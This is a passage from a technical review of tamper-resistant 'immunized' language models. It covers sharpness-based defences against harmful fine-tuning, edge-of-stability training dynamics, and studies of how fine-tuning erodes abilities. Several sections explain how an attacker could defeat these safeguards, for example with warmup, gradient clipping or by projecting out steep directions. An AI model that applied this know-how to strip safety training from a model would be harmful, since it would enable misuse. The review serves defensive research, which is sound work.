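Raising the sharpness at the released weights is enough to raise ℓ, because ℓ is at least as large as the sharpness at any point. Rosati and colleagues connect this sharpness to the weight matrices, whose singular values are far easier to compute than the Hessian's. In a network with one weight per layer and output w₃w₂w₁x, the slope of the output with respect to w₁ is w₃w₂x, and this slope changes with w₃ at a rate of w₂x. Making w₂ a hundred times larger therefore makes this second derivative a hundred times larger.

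In a real network, each layer is a matrix, and the Hessian contains a block of second derivatives for each pair of layers. Some of these blocks have the form ABC, where B is the weight matrix of a third layer, and A and C depend on the data and the rest of the network. A matrix's largest singular value is at least as large as that of any of its blocks, which leads to the bound

sharpness ≥ σᵣ(A) × σ₁(B) × σₛ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂.

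σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, and σᵣ(A) and σₛ(C) are singular values of the other two factors, with r and s chosen to make the bound as strong as possible. Sharpness in this bound means the Hessian's largest singular value, which also counts strong negative curvature. The angles θ₁ and θ₂ measure how closely the output directions of one matrix match the directions the next one amplifies. Both cosines are 1 when the match is perfect. If either cosine is zero, the bound is zero and therefore useless, so a developer may have to enlarge more singular values or modify more layers.

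Rosati and colleagues also prove that, with bounded data and well-behaved activation functions, a developer can raise the sharpness without limit only through the weight matrices. But enlarging a weight matrix normally changes the model's outputs, which would ruin the model for its users.

### The same model can be flat or sharp

A developer can keep the outputs fixed by rescaling one layer and undoing the change in the next. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used such rescalings to challenge the belief that flat minima make a network work well on new data. They studied networks with rectifier (ReLU) units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the input of such a unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next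 layer's by α leaves the network's outputs exactly the same.

When this rescaling shrinks a layer's weights by a factor of α, the gradient in that layer grows by α and the second derivatives by α². In the layer whose weights grow, the gradient and second derivatives shrink by the same factors. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero has an equivalent minimum with arbitrarily high sharpness. They also show that in deeper networks, rescaling can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen level at once, where r is the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian and n is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

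The smallest example has two weights and the loss

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The model multiplies its input by w₁w₂, and the loss is zero whenever this product is 1. At any such point, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂². It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the model computes the same function at both points. The sharpness of a solution is at least 2 and has no upper limit.

Rosati and colleagues call a change of this kind a spectral reparameterization. After the change, the Hessian's largest singular value must be at least a chosen level c, and the model's outputs must stay within a small tolerance of the original outputs. The ReLU rescaling isn't exact for the activation functions in most language models, so Rosati and colleagues use a different construction with the same goal.

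The definition places no condition on the useful task, and Rosati and colleagues consider only changes that slow training on all data. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, require an immunized model to be at least as easy to train on the useful task as it was before.

### A sharp model that learns in one step

The two-weight model also gives a simple test of whether sharpness slows learning. Suppose an attacker wants the product to be 2 instead of 1, so the loss becomes ½(w₁w₂ − 2)². At the starting point (10, 0.1), the gradient is (−0.1, −10). One step of gradient descent with η = 0.01 changes w₁ to 10.001 and w₂ to 0.2, giving a product of 2.0002, which is almost exactly the attacker's target.

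From (1, 1), the same learning rate gives a product of only 1.0201. The sharp version learns much faster at this rate, but an attacker starting from the flat version could also finish in one step with a learning rate of about 0.41.

The condition number does not predict this. For the new target, the Hessian at (10, 0.1) is diagonal, with entries 0.01 and 100, so its condition number is 10,000, compared with 1 at (1, 1). Learning still takes one step after this rescaling of the weights, because almost all of the gradient lies along the steep direction. The descent lemma's estimate of the drop in loss is the squared gradient length divided by twice the sharpness. Here that is 100.01/200, or about 0.5, which is the whole starting loss.

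Rescaling can still slow the learning of something else. Add a third weight v that starts at 0 and has to reach 1, and leave the target for w₁w₂ at 1:

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + ½(v − 1)².

From (1, 1), training is stable at a learning rate of 0.5, and v covers 99% of the distance in 7 steps. From (10, 0.1), small errors in w₁ and w₂ grow at any rate above about 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, v needs about 460 steps to cover the same distance. In this case the sharp weights limit the learning rate without speeding up v.

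Sharpness can therefore speed up learning that uses the rescaled weights and slow down learning that relies on other weights. Rosati and colleagues note that, with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, a moderate increase in the weights' singular values can similarly speed up training because it also makes the gradients larger.

Their defence relies on much larger increases in sharpness. They observe that many language models fail to learn at learning rates below about 10⁻⁶, and they try to make the loss so sharp that any higher rate is unstable, which would leave no usable learning rate. For plain gradient descent, this requires a sharpness above 2 million.

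However, the lowest useful learning rate can also fall. At (1,000, 0.001), the two-weight model has a sharpness of about a million, but one step at a rate of 10⁻⁶ still takes the product from 1 to 2. The defence works only if the harmful task depends on weights whose gradients haven't grown enough to make up for the lower rate, as with v in the larger example. Experiments are needed to find out whether harmful tasks in language models depend on such weights.

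### Why small gradients matter too

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* starts from the same weakness in the argument. The classical result gives only an upper bound on the remaining error, but proving that learning must be slow requires a lower bound.

The paper derives bounds in both directions for a loss whose curvature lies between σ_min and σ_max everywhere, with both values positive. Let Gₜ be the gap between the loss after t steps and its lowest value, gᵢ the length of the gradient after i steps, and q = 1 − 1/κ. For a learning rate η below 2/σ_max, the upper bound is

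Gₜ ≤ qᵗG₀ + [(ησ_max − 1)²/(2σ_max)] × Σ q^(t−1−i) gᵢ².

If κ is above 2 and η is at least 1/(κσ_max), the lower bound is

Gₜ ≥ q^(3t) G₀ − [η − 1/(κσ_max)] × (1 − 1/κ²) × Σ q^(3(t−1−i)) gᵢ².

Both sums run from i = 0 to t − 1. The published theorem omits the i = 0 term, but the recursion in its proof includes it, and the lower bound can fail without that term. A similar lower bound covers smaller learning rates. At η = 1/σ_max, the sum in the upper bound drops out, leaving only the classical rate.

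In the lower bound, the first term stays large if the condition number is large. The second term subtracts an amount that depends on the squared gradients, so large gradients can cancel the protection. The bowl with curvatures of 100 and 1 has a condition number of 100 wherever the weights start. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting loss of 1, the squared gradient length is 200 if the weights start on the steep axis. The lower bound is then negative, so it doesn't rule out finishing in one step, which is what happens. If the weights start on the shallow axis, the squared gradient length is only 2, and the bound guarantees that at least 95% of the loss remains after one step. In fact, 98% remains.

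A simpler calculation gives the same lesson. A convex loss never falls below its tangent, so one step can't lower it by more than η times the squared gradient length. If the learning rate is below the stability threshold, gradient descent on a convex loss also never makes the gradient longer. Lowering the loss by an amount D therefore takes at least

σ_max × D/(2g₀²)

steps, where g₀ is the length of the gradient at the released weights. Unlike the step counts from Rosati and colleagues, this is a number of steps that an attacker using plain gradient descent needs. Raising the sharpness a hundredfold raises it a hundredfold, but only if the gradient stays the same. Rescaling the weights can raise the squared gradient as much as the sharpness, and then the attacker needs no more steps than before.

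The developer therefore wants a plateau on which the harmful-task loss is still high. A small gradient alone could also mean that the model already performs the harmful task well. The paper's assumptions also connect plateaus to the condition number, because they imply

2σ_min × G ≤ g² ≤ 2σ_max × G.

The gradient can be small while the gap G is large only if σ_min is small. So a plateau far from the harmful optimum implies a large condition number, unless σ_max is also small. But a large condition number doesn't imply a plateau, as the example starting on the steep axis shows.

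A plateau isn't enough on its own either, since a flat loss lets an attacker raise the learning rate. In the formula for the number of steps, a smaller σ_max means fewer steps. The two arguments are complementary, because high sharpness keeps the learning rate low and a small gradient limits the progress made in each step.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* turns this into a training method called BECON. While the model learns to refuse harmful requests, BECON takes a trial step of fixed length ρ down the harmful-task gradient and penalizes any fall in the harmful loss. For a small ρ, this fall is about ρ times the gradient length, so the penalty encourages a plateau. BECON also tries to raise the condition number by splitting each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups, then raising the largest squared gradient length among the groups and lowering the smallest.

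The theory gives less support to the curvature terms. The squared gradient lengths bound the largest and smallest nonzero singular values of an approximation to the Hessian. The proof that this approximation is correct on average requires answers sampled from the model's own predictions, but the implementation uses the answers in the harmful dataset. The two goals are also in tension, since one calls for a small overall gradient and the other for a large gradient in at least one group. Both can hold if the groups' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. In the paper's tests, the plateau penalty alone limited harm more than the curvature terms alone.

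### How much protection a delay can give

These guarantees assume full-batch gradient descent on a convex loss. A neural network's loss has directions of negative curvature, so the gradient can grow as the weights move, and fine-tuning may speed up once the attacker leaves the plateau. Adam also weakens the effect of a plateau. With plain gradient descent, a gradient ten times smaller makes the step ten times shorter, and the loss falls about a hundred times less. Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, so the step keeps roughly the same length and the loss falls only about ten times less.

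Even where the lower bound applies, it guarantees only a delay, because its first term, q^(3t)G₀, shrinks towards zero as training continues. With a condition number of 10,000, this term falls to 5% of the starting gap after 10,000 steps, before subtracting anything for the gradients.

Rosati and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of defences that slow convergence, including their own, an informed attacker can restore fast training with a linear increase in model size. They conclude that slowing convergence can't guarantee security against well-resourced attackers, though it may deter people with little skill or computing power.

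Rosati and colleagues see more promise in preventing accidental tampering, since a customer who isn't trying to defeat the defence has no reason to make the effort to undo it. But a spectral reparameterization that slows training on all data also stops this customer from adapting the model to harmless tasks. A developer would need a version that slows training only on harmful data, which they leave to future work.

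## How sharpness behaves in measured training runs

A defence that relies on sharpness works only if the loss stays sharp while the attacker trains. Researchers have measured sharpness throughout many ordinary training runs. It usually rises to a level that depends on the learning rate, and when it starts above that level, training often lowers it. Almost all of these runs started from random weights rather than a finished model, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

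### Sharpness rises until the learning rate stops it

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues of several small networks during SGD training. Most were image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and one was a recurrent language model. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128 images, the eigenvalues of two classifiers grew quickly in the first few passes through the data, peaked, and then declined. Larger learning rates and smaller batches each made the peak lower and earlier.

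They also tested how well the length of SGD's usual step suited the steepest direction. Early in training, they moved the weights along that direction alone, using steps of different lengths. Doubling the usual step raised the loss by 2% to 3% on average, and quadrupling it raised the loss by 11% to 13%, while halving it lowered the loss. SGD was in effect jumping from one side of a steep valley to the other and making little progress towards the bottom.

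Under SGD, the peak depends on the batch size as well as the learning rate, so it doesn't match a simple formula. Cohen and colleagues removed this complication by computing every gradient over the whole training set. Their main example is a small network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 2/600, which gives a stability threshold of 600, the sharpness rose through nearly all of training but had not reached the threshold when training ended. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

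At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the steepest direction, a little farther each time. For about 200 steps the bounces were too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked. It soon started falling again, though unevenly, whereas a quadratic loss would have diverged. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of the run. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

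To check that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, they lowered the rate partway through a run, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped near the new threshold. They found the same pattern in eleven small architectures with two different losses, in larger image classifiers on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and in a Transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) on a small set of Wikipedia text.

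When Cohen and colleagues trained one of the larger classifiers with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 to stay under the threshold throughout training, which would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5, the network trained on the edge of stability and finished in 329 steps, about 50 times faster.

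"Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability" reports that training was slower when the learning rate at each step was 1 divided by the current sharpness, the best choice according to the descent lemma, than when it was fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness. The fixed rate was faster even though it often made the loss go up. So an attacker who measures a model's sharpness and keeps the learning rate below the limit it sets may do worse than one who ignores sharpness.

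Progressive sharpening was weaker in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, sharpness tends to fall at the end of training because this loss curves less once the network is confident in the right answers. Cohen and colleagues don't know why progressive sharpening happens.

### Why training does not diverge

Damian and colleagues explain the edge of stability as a cycle with four stages. A small extension of the earlier toy loss, ½sx², reproduces it. In that loss, s is the curvature along x, and bouncing in x lowers s, but nothing raises s. Subtracting 50s supplies the missing upward pull:

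L = ½sx² − 50s.

At η = 0.01, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.01s and adds 0.5 − 0.005x² to s. The threshold is s = 200.

1. **Progressive sharpening.** While x is small, s rises by about 0.5 per step.
2. **Blowup.** Once s passes 200, x changes sign at every step and grows. If x is 0.1 when s crosses the threshold, it reaches about 10 after 45 steps, by which time s is about 221.
3. **Self-stabilization.** With x above 10, the amount added to s becomes negative. The bouncing continues to grow for a while, to a size of about 40, but s now falls by as much as 8 per step and drops below 200.
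4. **Return to stability.** Below the threshold, x shrinks again. The sharpness bottoms out at about 170, and then the slow rise resumes.

In a real network, the cubic term of the loss pushes sharpness down. During the oscillation, this term tilts the gradient towards higher sharpness, and gradient descent steps in the opposite direction. The push grows with the square of the oscillation's size, so it is negligible at first but later exceeds the upward pull. The two balance when the oscillation has size √(2α/β), where α is the strength of the upward pull and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. In the toy loss, α is 50 and β is 1, so s begins to fall when the oscillation reaches 10.

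The loss can keep falling because the cycle involves only two directions, the one in which the weights bounce and the one in which sharpness changes. The weights move almost as usual in all other directions. Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of an idealized method that lowers the loss while never letting the sharpness exceed 2/η. Their predictions of loss and sharpness were accurate for two small image classifiers and a two-layer Transformer that classified sentences by sentiment. With a logistic loss, they often needed a more general version of the equations.

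The proof covers only a limited number of steps. It does not cover the case of several unstable directions, where the behaviour looked much more chaotic in the paper's experiments. The paper also assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it.

### Starting above the threshold

In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, sharpness usually started below the threshold of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and rose to it. A deliberately sharp model would start above the threshold. The closest known phenomenon to this is the catapult effect, which Cohen and colleagues credit to Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020), who found that when the initial sharpness is above 2/η, the loss may shoot up and then come down in a flatter region where training is stable at that learning rate.

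The two-weight model from the discussion of rescaling also shows this. Let the loss be ½(w₁w₂)², which is zero when the product of the weights is zero. Close to a minimum, the sharpness is about w₁² + w₂², and each step of gradient descent changes this sum by

η(w₁w₂)² × [η(w₁² + w₂²) − 4].

As long as the sum is below 4/η, the bracket is negative and every step makes the model flatter. With η = 0.01, the stability threshold is 200 and the sum shrinks if it is below 400. When training starts from (15, 0.1), where the sharpness is about 225, the loss rises from 1.1 to about 185 in 14 steps. It then falls towards zero, and the sharpness settles near 170. When training starts from (21, 0.1), where the sharpness is about 441, each step makes the sum larger and training diverges.

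In this toy problem, training recovers if the sharpness is up to twice the threshold. Real networks don't have a single limit like this. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which the learning rate could reach 40 divided by the sharpness, or 20 times the usual threshold, before a single step raised the loss. This was early in training, when sharpness was naturally falling. But some networks diverge even though they start below the threshold.

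### Initialization, warmup and clipping

In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) measured how the starting point and the training recipe affect stability. They trained larger networks than most earlier studies had, including image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and six-layer Transformers for language modelling and translation. On every dataset, training succeeded only when the sharpness fell to about 2/η or lower. Some networks started above this level and recovered after a brief period of instability, but those that started farther above it were more likely to diverge.

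They came closest to deliberately increasing sharpness when they multiplied all of a network's initial weights by a constant. One CIFAR-10 classifier, trained without the normalization layers that usually help stability, diverged at a learning rate of 0.1. When they multiplied its initial weights by 1.5, its sharpness rose and it diverged at any learning rate above 0.01. This rescaling also changes the network's outputs, unlike the rescalings a developer would use on a finished model.

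Learning rate warmup, which means starting with a tiny learning rate and gradually raising it to its full value, prevented divergence. Without warmup, the classifier diverged within three steps at a learning rate of 0.1. When Gilmer and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the sharpness fell steadily and training succeeded. Training from a poorer starting point also succeeded with warmup, but diverged without it at the same settings.

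During warmup, the sharpness often followed 2/η closely as the learning rate η rose. Each increase in η lowers this threshold to slightly below the current sharpness, self-stabilization brings the sharpness back down, and η can rise again. Damian and colleagues also suggest this explanation, and add that if the sharpness starts far above 2/η, the weights may diverge before self-stabilization can act. Warmup avoids this by keeping the gap small.

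Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a chosen limit. Steep regions tend to produce long gradients, so clipping reduces the step when a full step might move the weights a long way. In one experiment, Gilmer and colleagues compared clipping with GradInit, a method that adjusts the initial weights to make training easier, and found that both greatly reduced sharpness. Some of their networks could use even higher learning rates when warmup and clipping were combined.

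Warmup doesn't always prevent divergence. Some translation models diverged even with 4,000 warmup steps, and one type of image classifier diverged at learning rates above 0.1 with or without warmup.

Low initial sharpness doesn't guarantee stable training either. Gilmer and colleagues used MetaInit to give the CIFAR-10 classifier very low initial sharpness, which let it train at a learning rate of 0.1 without warmup, but the sharpness still rose to the threshold. In another run that started from MetaInit, the sharpness grew so quickly that training diverged within 100 steps. They conclude that measuring initial sharpness isn't always enough to predict whether a network will be easy to train. Likewise, a developer who measures a defended model's sharpness only at release may not be able to predict how hard the model will be to fine-tune.

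They also found that high curvature can limit the benefit of larger batches. Larger batches give more accurate gradients, but an attacker gains little speed from them unless the learning rate can also increase.

### Why small batches give flatter models

Fine-tuning normally uses small batches, and under SGD the sharpness doesn't settle at 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues found that it sometimes doesn't settle at any fixed value, although large learning rates and small batches both keep it lower. In one example from Jastrzębski and colleagues, the learning rate was 0.005, so 2/η was 400, but the sharpness peaked at about 160.

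Andreyev and Beneventano's edge of stochastic stability accounts for this, because it depends on batch sharpness (the curvature of each batch's loss along its own gradient), which can be much higher than the sharpness of the full loss. Suppose there are only two batches, with losses ½ × 100x² and ½ × 100y². The full loss is their average, which has a curvature of 50 in both directions, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to a learning rate of 0.04. But each batch's gradient points along the direction in which that batch has a curvature of 100, so the batch sharpness is 100 and SGD is stable only up to 0.02.

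SGD can therefore be at its own stability limit while the sharpness of the full loss is well below 2/η, so a developer who measures only the full-loss sharpness would overestimate the learning rates that are stable with small batches. The effect of momentum on this limit also depends on the batch size, as Lee and Lee (2026) note in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*.

### Adam and language models

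For Adam, it is the preconditioned sharpness that levels off. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* showed this for full-batch training, and Kalra and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models trained with AdamW. Their models had 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, and each step used about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text. At a constant learning rate, the preconditioned sharpness rose to the threshold and then oscillated around it.

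Another experiment used a schedule closer to normal practice, in which the learning rate rises, stays constant and then decays. Preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, remained at the threshold during the constant phase, and rose again as the learning rate decayed. Adam's rescaling therefore doesn't prevent warmup from flattening a model, at least by the measure that matters for Adam's stability.

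To study larger models, Kalra and colleagues used critical sharpness, their low-compute proxy based on the learning rate at which the optimizer's next step would raise the loss. They find that rate by doubling or halving a trial value until they have bracketed the rate, then narrowing the bracket by binary search.

The first comparison of the measures used small image classifiers. With full-batch training, the true sharpness rose gradually, but critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then jumped to the threshold. With smaller batches, the two rose together. In the 100-million-parameter language models, critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness throughout training but remained somewhat below the threshold, as expected, because it also reflects the flatter directions in which a step moves the weights. Critical sharpness seems to be a good guide to whether sharpness is rising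 or falling, but a weaker guide to its exact level.

Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness at saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. Its developers had trained it on 4 trillion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mix. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start and then rose through the rest of both phases. This fits the smaller runs, since the learning rate was decaying and the threshold was rising for almost all of that time.

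Kalra and colleagues didn't have the original optimizer state for these measurements, so they approximated it by updating Adam's running averages for 100 steps with the weights held fixed. Their batches were also about 60 times smaller than the original ones, which changes the threshold. The results are good evidence that sharpness rose, but they don't show how close OLMo-2 was to its edge of stability.

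If other language models behave like OLMo-2, a model is near its sharpest at the end of training, when the learning rate is lowest. People routinely fine-tune such models successfully, so a defence that uses sharpness to resist fine-tuning would have to add far more of it than ordinary training does.

Kalra and colleagues also computed the relative version of the measure, which takes the update from one dataset and the loss from another, for different mixtures of mathematics and pre-training text. The results suggested that about 70% pre-training text would allow the highest learning rate without raising the loss on any of the tasks they measured. They then trained OLMo-2 7B for another billion tokens at various mixtures and learning rates. The best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge was about 60% pre-training text at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. For mathematics alone, the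 best results came from little pre-training text and learning rates high enough to raise the pre-training loss, but these settings reduced general knowledge. Curvature measured at the start was therefore a useful guide to the effects of fine-tuning, though the experiment covered only one model and one pair of skills.

### What depends on the optimizer

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (September 2026) examines how much of this behaviour comes from the optimizer and how much from the network itself. Lee and Lee trained three small CIFAR-10 classifiers for 200,000 steps per run, with batches of 4,096 images and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. They used ten optimizers, including plain SGD and several kinds of momentum. They left out Adam and other optimizers that rescale each weight separately, so their results don't directly cover the usual way of fine-tuning language models.

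Momentum makes steps longer as well as smoother. With a constant gradient, standard momentum of 0.9 eventually moves the weights ten times as far per step as plain SGD. Lee and Lee correct for this by multiplying the learning rate by ten, which they call the effective learning rate. After this correction, they found three ranges:

- At low effective learning rates, the final sharpness was below its starting value, and the loss barely fell.
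- At middle rates, the loss fell faster, and progressive sharpening took the sharpness above its starting value. The curves for different optimizers still nearly coincided.
- At high rates, training reached the edge of stability. Each optimizer then had its own threshold, and the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate.

The low range probably has more to do with how far the weights moved than with a special kind of training. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, 200,000 steps of SGD move the weights about as far as two steps at 0.01, so these runs never got past the beginning of training. Kalra and colleagues likewise describe an early drop in sharpness as typical of longer runs.

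The results at high learning rates matter more for a sharp model. Lee and Lee found that sharpness rises over a run only if it starts below the level where it settles. When they set the learning rate high enough, sharpness ended below its starting value. Three architectures trained with the same optimizer also settled at the same sharpness once they reached the edge of stability. So if training doesn't diverge at a high learning rate, the learning rate determines the model's final sharpness, and the starting sharpness no longer matters much.

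### Steep directions carry little of the learning

Steep directions limit the learning rate, but whether they slow an attacker also depends on which directions learning happens in. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) seemed to show that learning happens almost entirely in the steep ones. In a classifier with k classes, about k eigenvalues of the Hessian are much larger than the rest, and soon after training begins the gradient lies mostly along the corresponding eigenvectors. These eigenvectors are often called the dominant directions, and the rest are called the bulk.

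Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by changing the updates. They trained three small networks with ordinary SGD until about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the dominant directions. They then continued training in two versions, one that kept only the part of each update along the dominant directions and one that removed that part. They recomputed the directions at each step.

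When updates kept only the dominant directions, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When updates excluded those directions, the loss fell as quickly as with ordinary SGD, even though most of every update had been thrown away. One of the classifiers was only 53% accurate on its training data when its updates were changed, so the effect isn't limited to networks that have almost finished learning.

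A quadratic example from the same paper explains the result. The loss is ½(1000x² + y²), and batch noise keeps x slightly away from zero. At x = 0.01, y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost exactly along x. But the steep x direction contributes only 0.05 to the loss, compared with 0.125 from the shallow y direction, and noise restores the error in x after each step removes it. Progress therefore has to come from reducing y, even though the gradient has only a small component in that direction. As this explanation predicts, when Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the gradient almost immediately stopped lining up with the dominant directions.

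Dominant-only updates also failed to train the network in tests at the edge of stability, and in tests with SAM, momentum and Adam. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the test with several computers that train separately and periodically average their weights. Training stalled or diverged when only the dominant part of the averaged updates was kept, but ran about as fast as before when that part was removed. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives exact conditions on the step size for each kind of update to lower the expected loss on a quadratic. These conditions depend on both the noise and the position of the weights.

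Jastrzębski and colleagues had already run a version of this experiment with only the steepest direction. Updates along that direction alone moved the network to a flatter region but raised the loss. Updates that excluded it reached about the same loss as ordinary SGD, but in a sharper region. So movement along the steepest direction contributes little to learning but helps keep sharpness down.

These results partly support the argument for sharpness as a defence, since most learning in ordinary networks seems to happen outside the steep directions. However, the steep directions in these experiments arose naturally, and those a developer creates by rescaling weights may be more useful for the attacker's task.

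The experiments also suggest that an attacker could get around the defence by finding the steep directions, removing them from each update or taking smaller steps along them, and using a higher learning rate everywhere else. When Jastrzębski and colleagues took smaller steps along the steepest directions, training was usually faster than with the same learning rate in every direction. It also reached sharper regions without hurting accuracy on new images. On a large language model, finding these directions repeatedly would take a lot of computation, especially if the developer has created thousands of them.

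### Starting from a model made sharp on purpose

High sharpness at release may not last, which is the main lesson for a defender. Warmup and gradient clipping are standard parts of fine-tuning recipes, so an attacker might flatten the model without knowing about the defence. In the two-weight catapult example, one jump lowered the sharpness by about a quarter. If an attacker could repeat this, raising the learning rate by a third each time, 30 jumps would reduce the sharpness from a million to below 200.

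However, none of these studies started near the sharpness that Rosati and colleagues aim for, which is above 2 million under plain gradient descent. The highest sharpness that Cohen and colleagues reported in their large classifier was 2,228, and Gilmer and colleagues made initial weights only 1.5 times larger. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a sharpness of 2 million is ten times the stability threshold, and both Gilmer and colleagues and Damian and colleagues expect divergence to become more likely as sharpness rises further above the threshold. Deliberately sharpened language models do diverge in some experiments. To probably avoid this, an attacker using plain gradient descent would have to start the warmup at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶.

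The number of steep directions may matter as much as their steepness. Self-stabilization is well understood for one unstable direction, but a developer who rescales many layers can create many. With several unstable directions, lowering the curvature along one could raise it along another. Nobody has shown that warmup works as reliably in that case, and Damian and colleagues saw chaotic behaviour with only a few unstable eigenvalues, which suggests that it might not.

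Fine-tuning also differs from these experiments because the attacker starts with a model that has abilities to lose. A network with random weights has none, so a temporary explosion in its loss only delays training. In the catapult example, the loss rose to more than 150 times its starting value before it came down. A similar spike in a language model could wipe out much of what it learned in pre-training, leaving the attacker with a flatter model that is easy to train but no longer useful. The studies that started above the threshold used networks with no earlier abilities and checked whether the training loss eventually fell. For a sharpened language model, it is more important to measure how much general ability survives the move to a flatter region.

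## How existing language models respond to fine-tuning

Several groups have measured how easily fine-tuning or other weight changes remove a finished language model's abilities. Nobody made these models sharp or flat on purpose, so the studies rely on differences that ordinary training produced.

### When more pre-training makes a worse model

Developers usually assume that a model with more pre-training is a better starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this on checkpoints saved during the pre-training of three open models, OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber-7B. They fine-tuned the checkpoints on two datasets that teach a model to follow instructions, Anthropic-HH and TULU, and on LLaVA, which teaches it to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint, they used the learning rate that gave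 the best result on the new task.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving as it trained on more text. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training scored up to 3% lower than the one with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint with only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer, Goyal and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, meaning that extra pre-training makes a model worse after someone modifies it.

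When fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, the model with longer pre-training did worse on both the new task and its old abilities. When fine-tuned on LLaVA, the score on the new task kept rising with more pre-training, but some old abilities got worse, including performance on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

The evidence from full-sized models is limited. The drops in OLMo-1B were small, and the OLMo models with 7 billion parameters didn't show the effect after pre-training on up to 3 trillion tokens. The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had seen more text but were also saved at a lower learning rate.

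To remove this second difference, Springer, Goyal and colleagues pre-trained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run. Most of their detailed results come from the 30-million-parameter model.

### Adding noise to the weights

The simplest test on these small models was to add random Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of each weight's initial values, and then measure perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

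The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. At first, extra pre-training still lowered the perplexity measured after adding noise, because the model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew. Beyond some point the sensitivity grew faster, and this perplexity began to rise. The point came earlier when more noise was added.

Like other random-perturbation measures, this test doesn't show whether the top eigenvalue was rising.

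Springer, Goyal and colleagues explain the turning point with a two-layer linear network, which learns a task as a series of features, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pre-training loss by σ². But if every weight then receives noise of standard deviation γ, the feature also adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss, where d is the width of the network. If 2dγ² is 1, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the expected loss by 6, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. With long enough training, the network reaches features so weak that learning them raises the expected loss.

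### Learning less and forgetting more

When the 30-million-parameter models were fine-tuned on six datasets at a fixed learning rate, longer pre-training led to a larger rise in web-text perplexity, and higher learning rates made the rise steeper. At high rates, perplexity on the new task sometimes got worse as well.

A fixed learning rate may be a poor choice for some checkpoints, so they also tuned it separately for each one, to get the best result on the new task. The effect of very long pre-training then depended on the dataset:

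| Fine-tuning dataset | New task became worse | Web-text perplexity became worse |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | No | Yes |
| Starcoder-Python (code) | No | Yes |
| MR (film reviews) | No | Yes |
| RTE (logical inference) | Yes | Yes |
| TREC (types of question) | Yes | No |
| SIQA (social situations) | No | No |

Forgetting was more common than failure to learn, and either could happen without the other. Springer, Goyal and colleagues think the outcome depends on how the best learning rate changes with longer pre-training. If it falls quickly, the smaller updates can make up for the greater sensitivity, and neither performance on the new task nor old abilities get worse. If it falls slowly, performance on the new task may keep improving while old abilities get worse. If it stays constant, both can get worse. A learning rate below the best one protects old abilities, but the model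 learns less of the new task.

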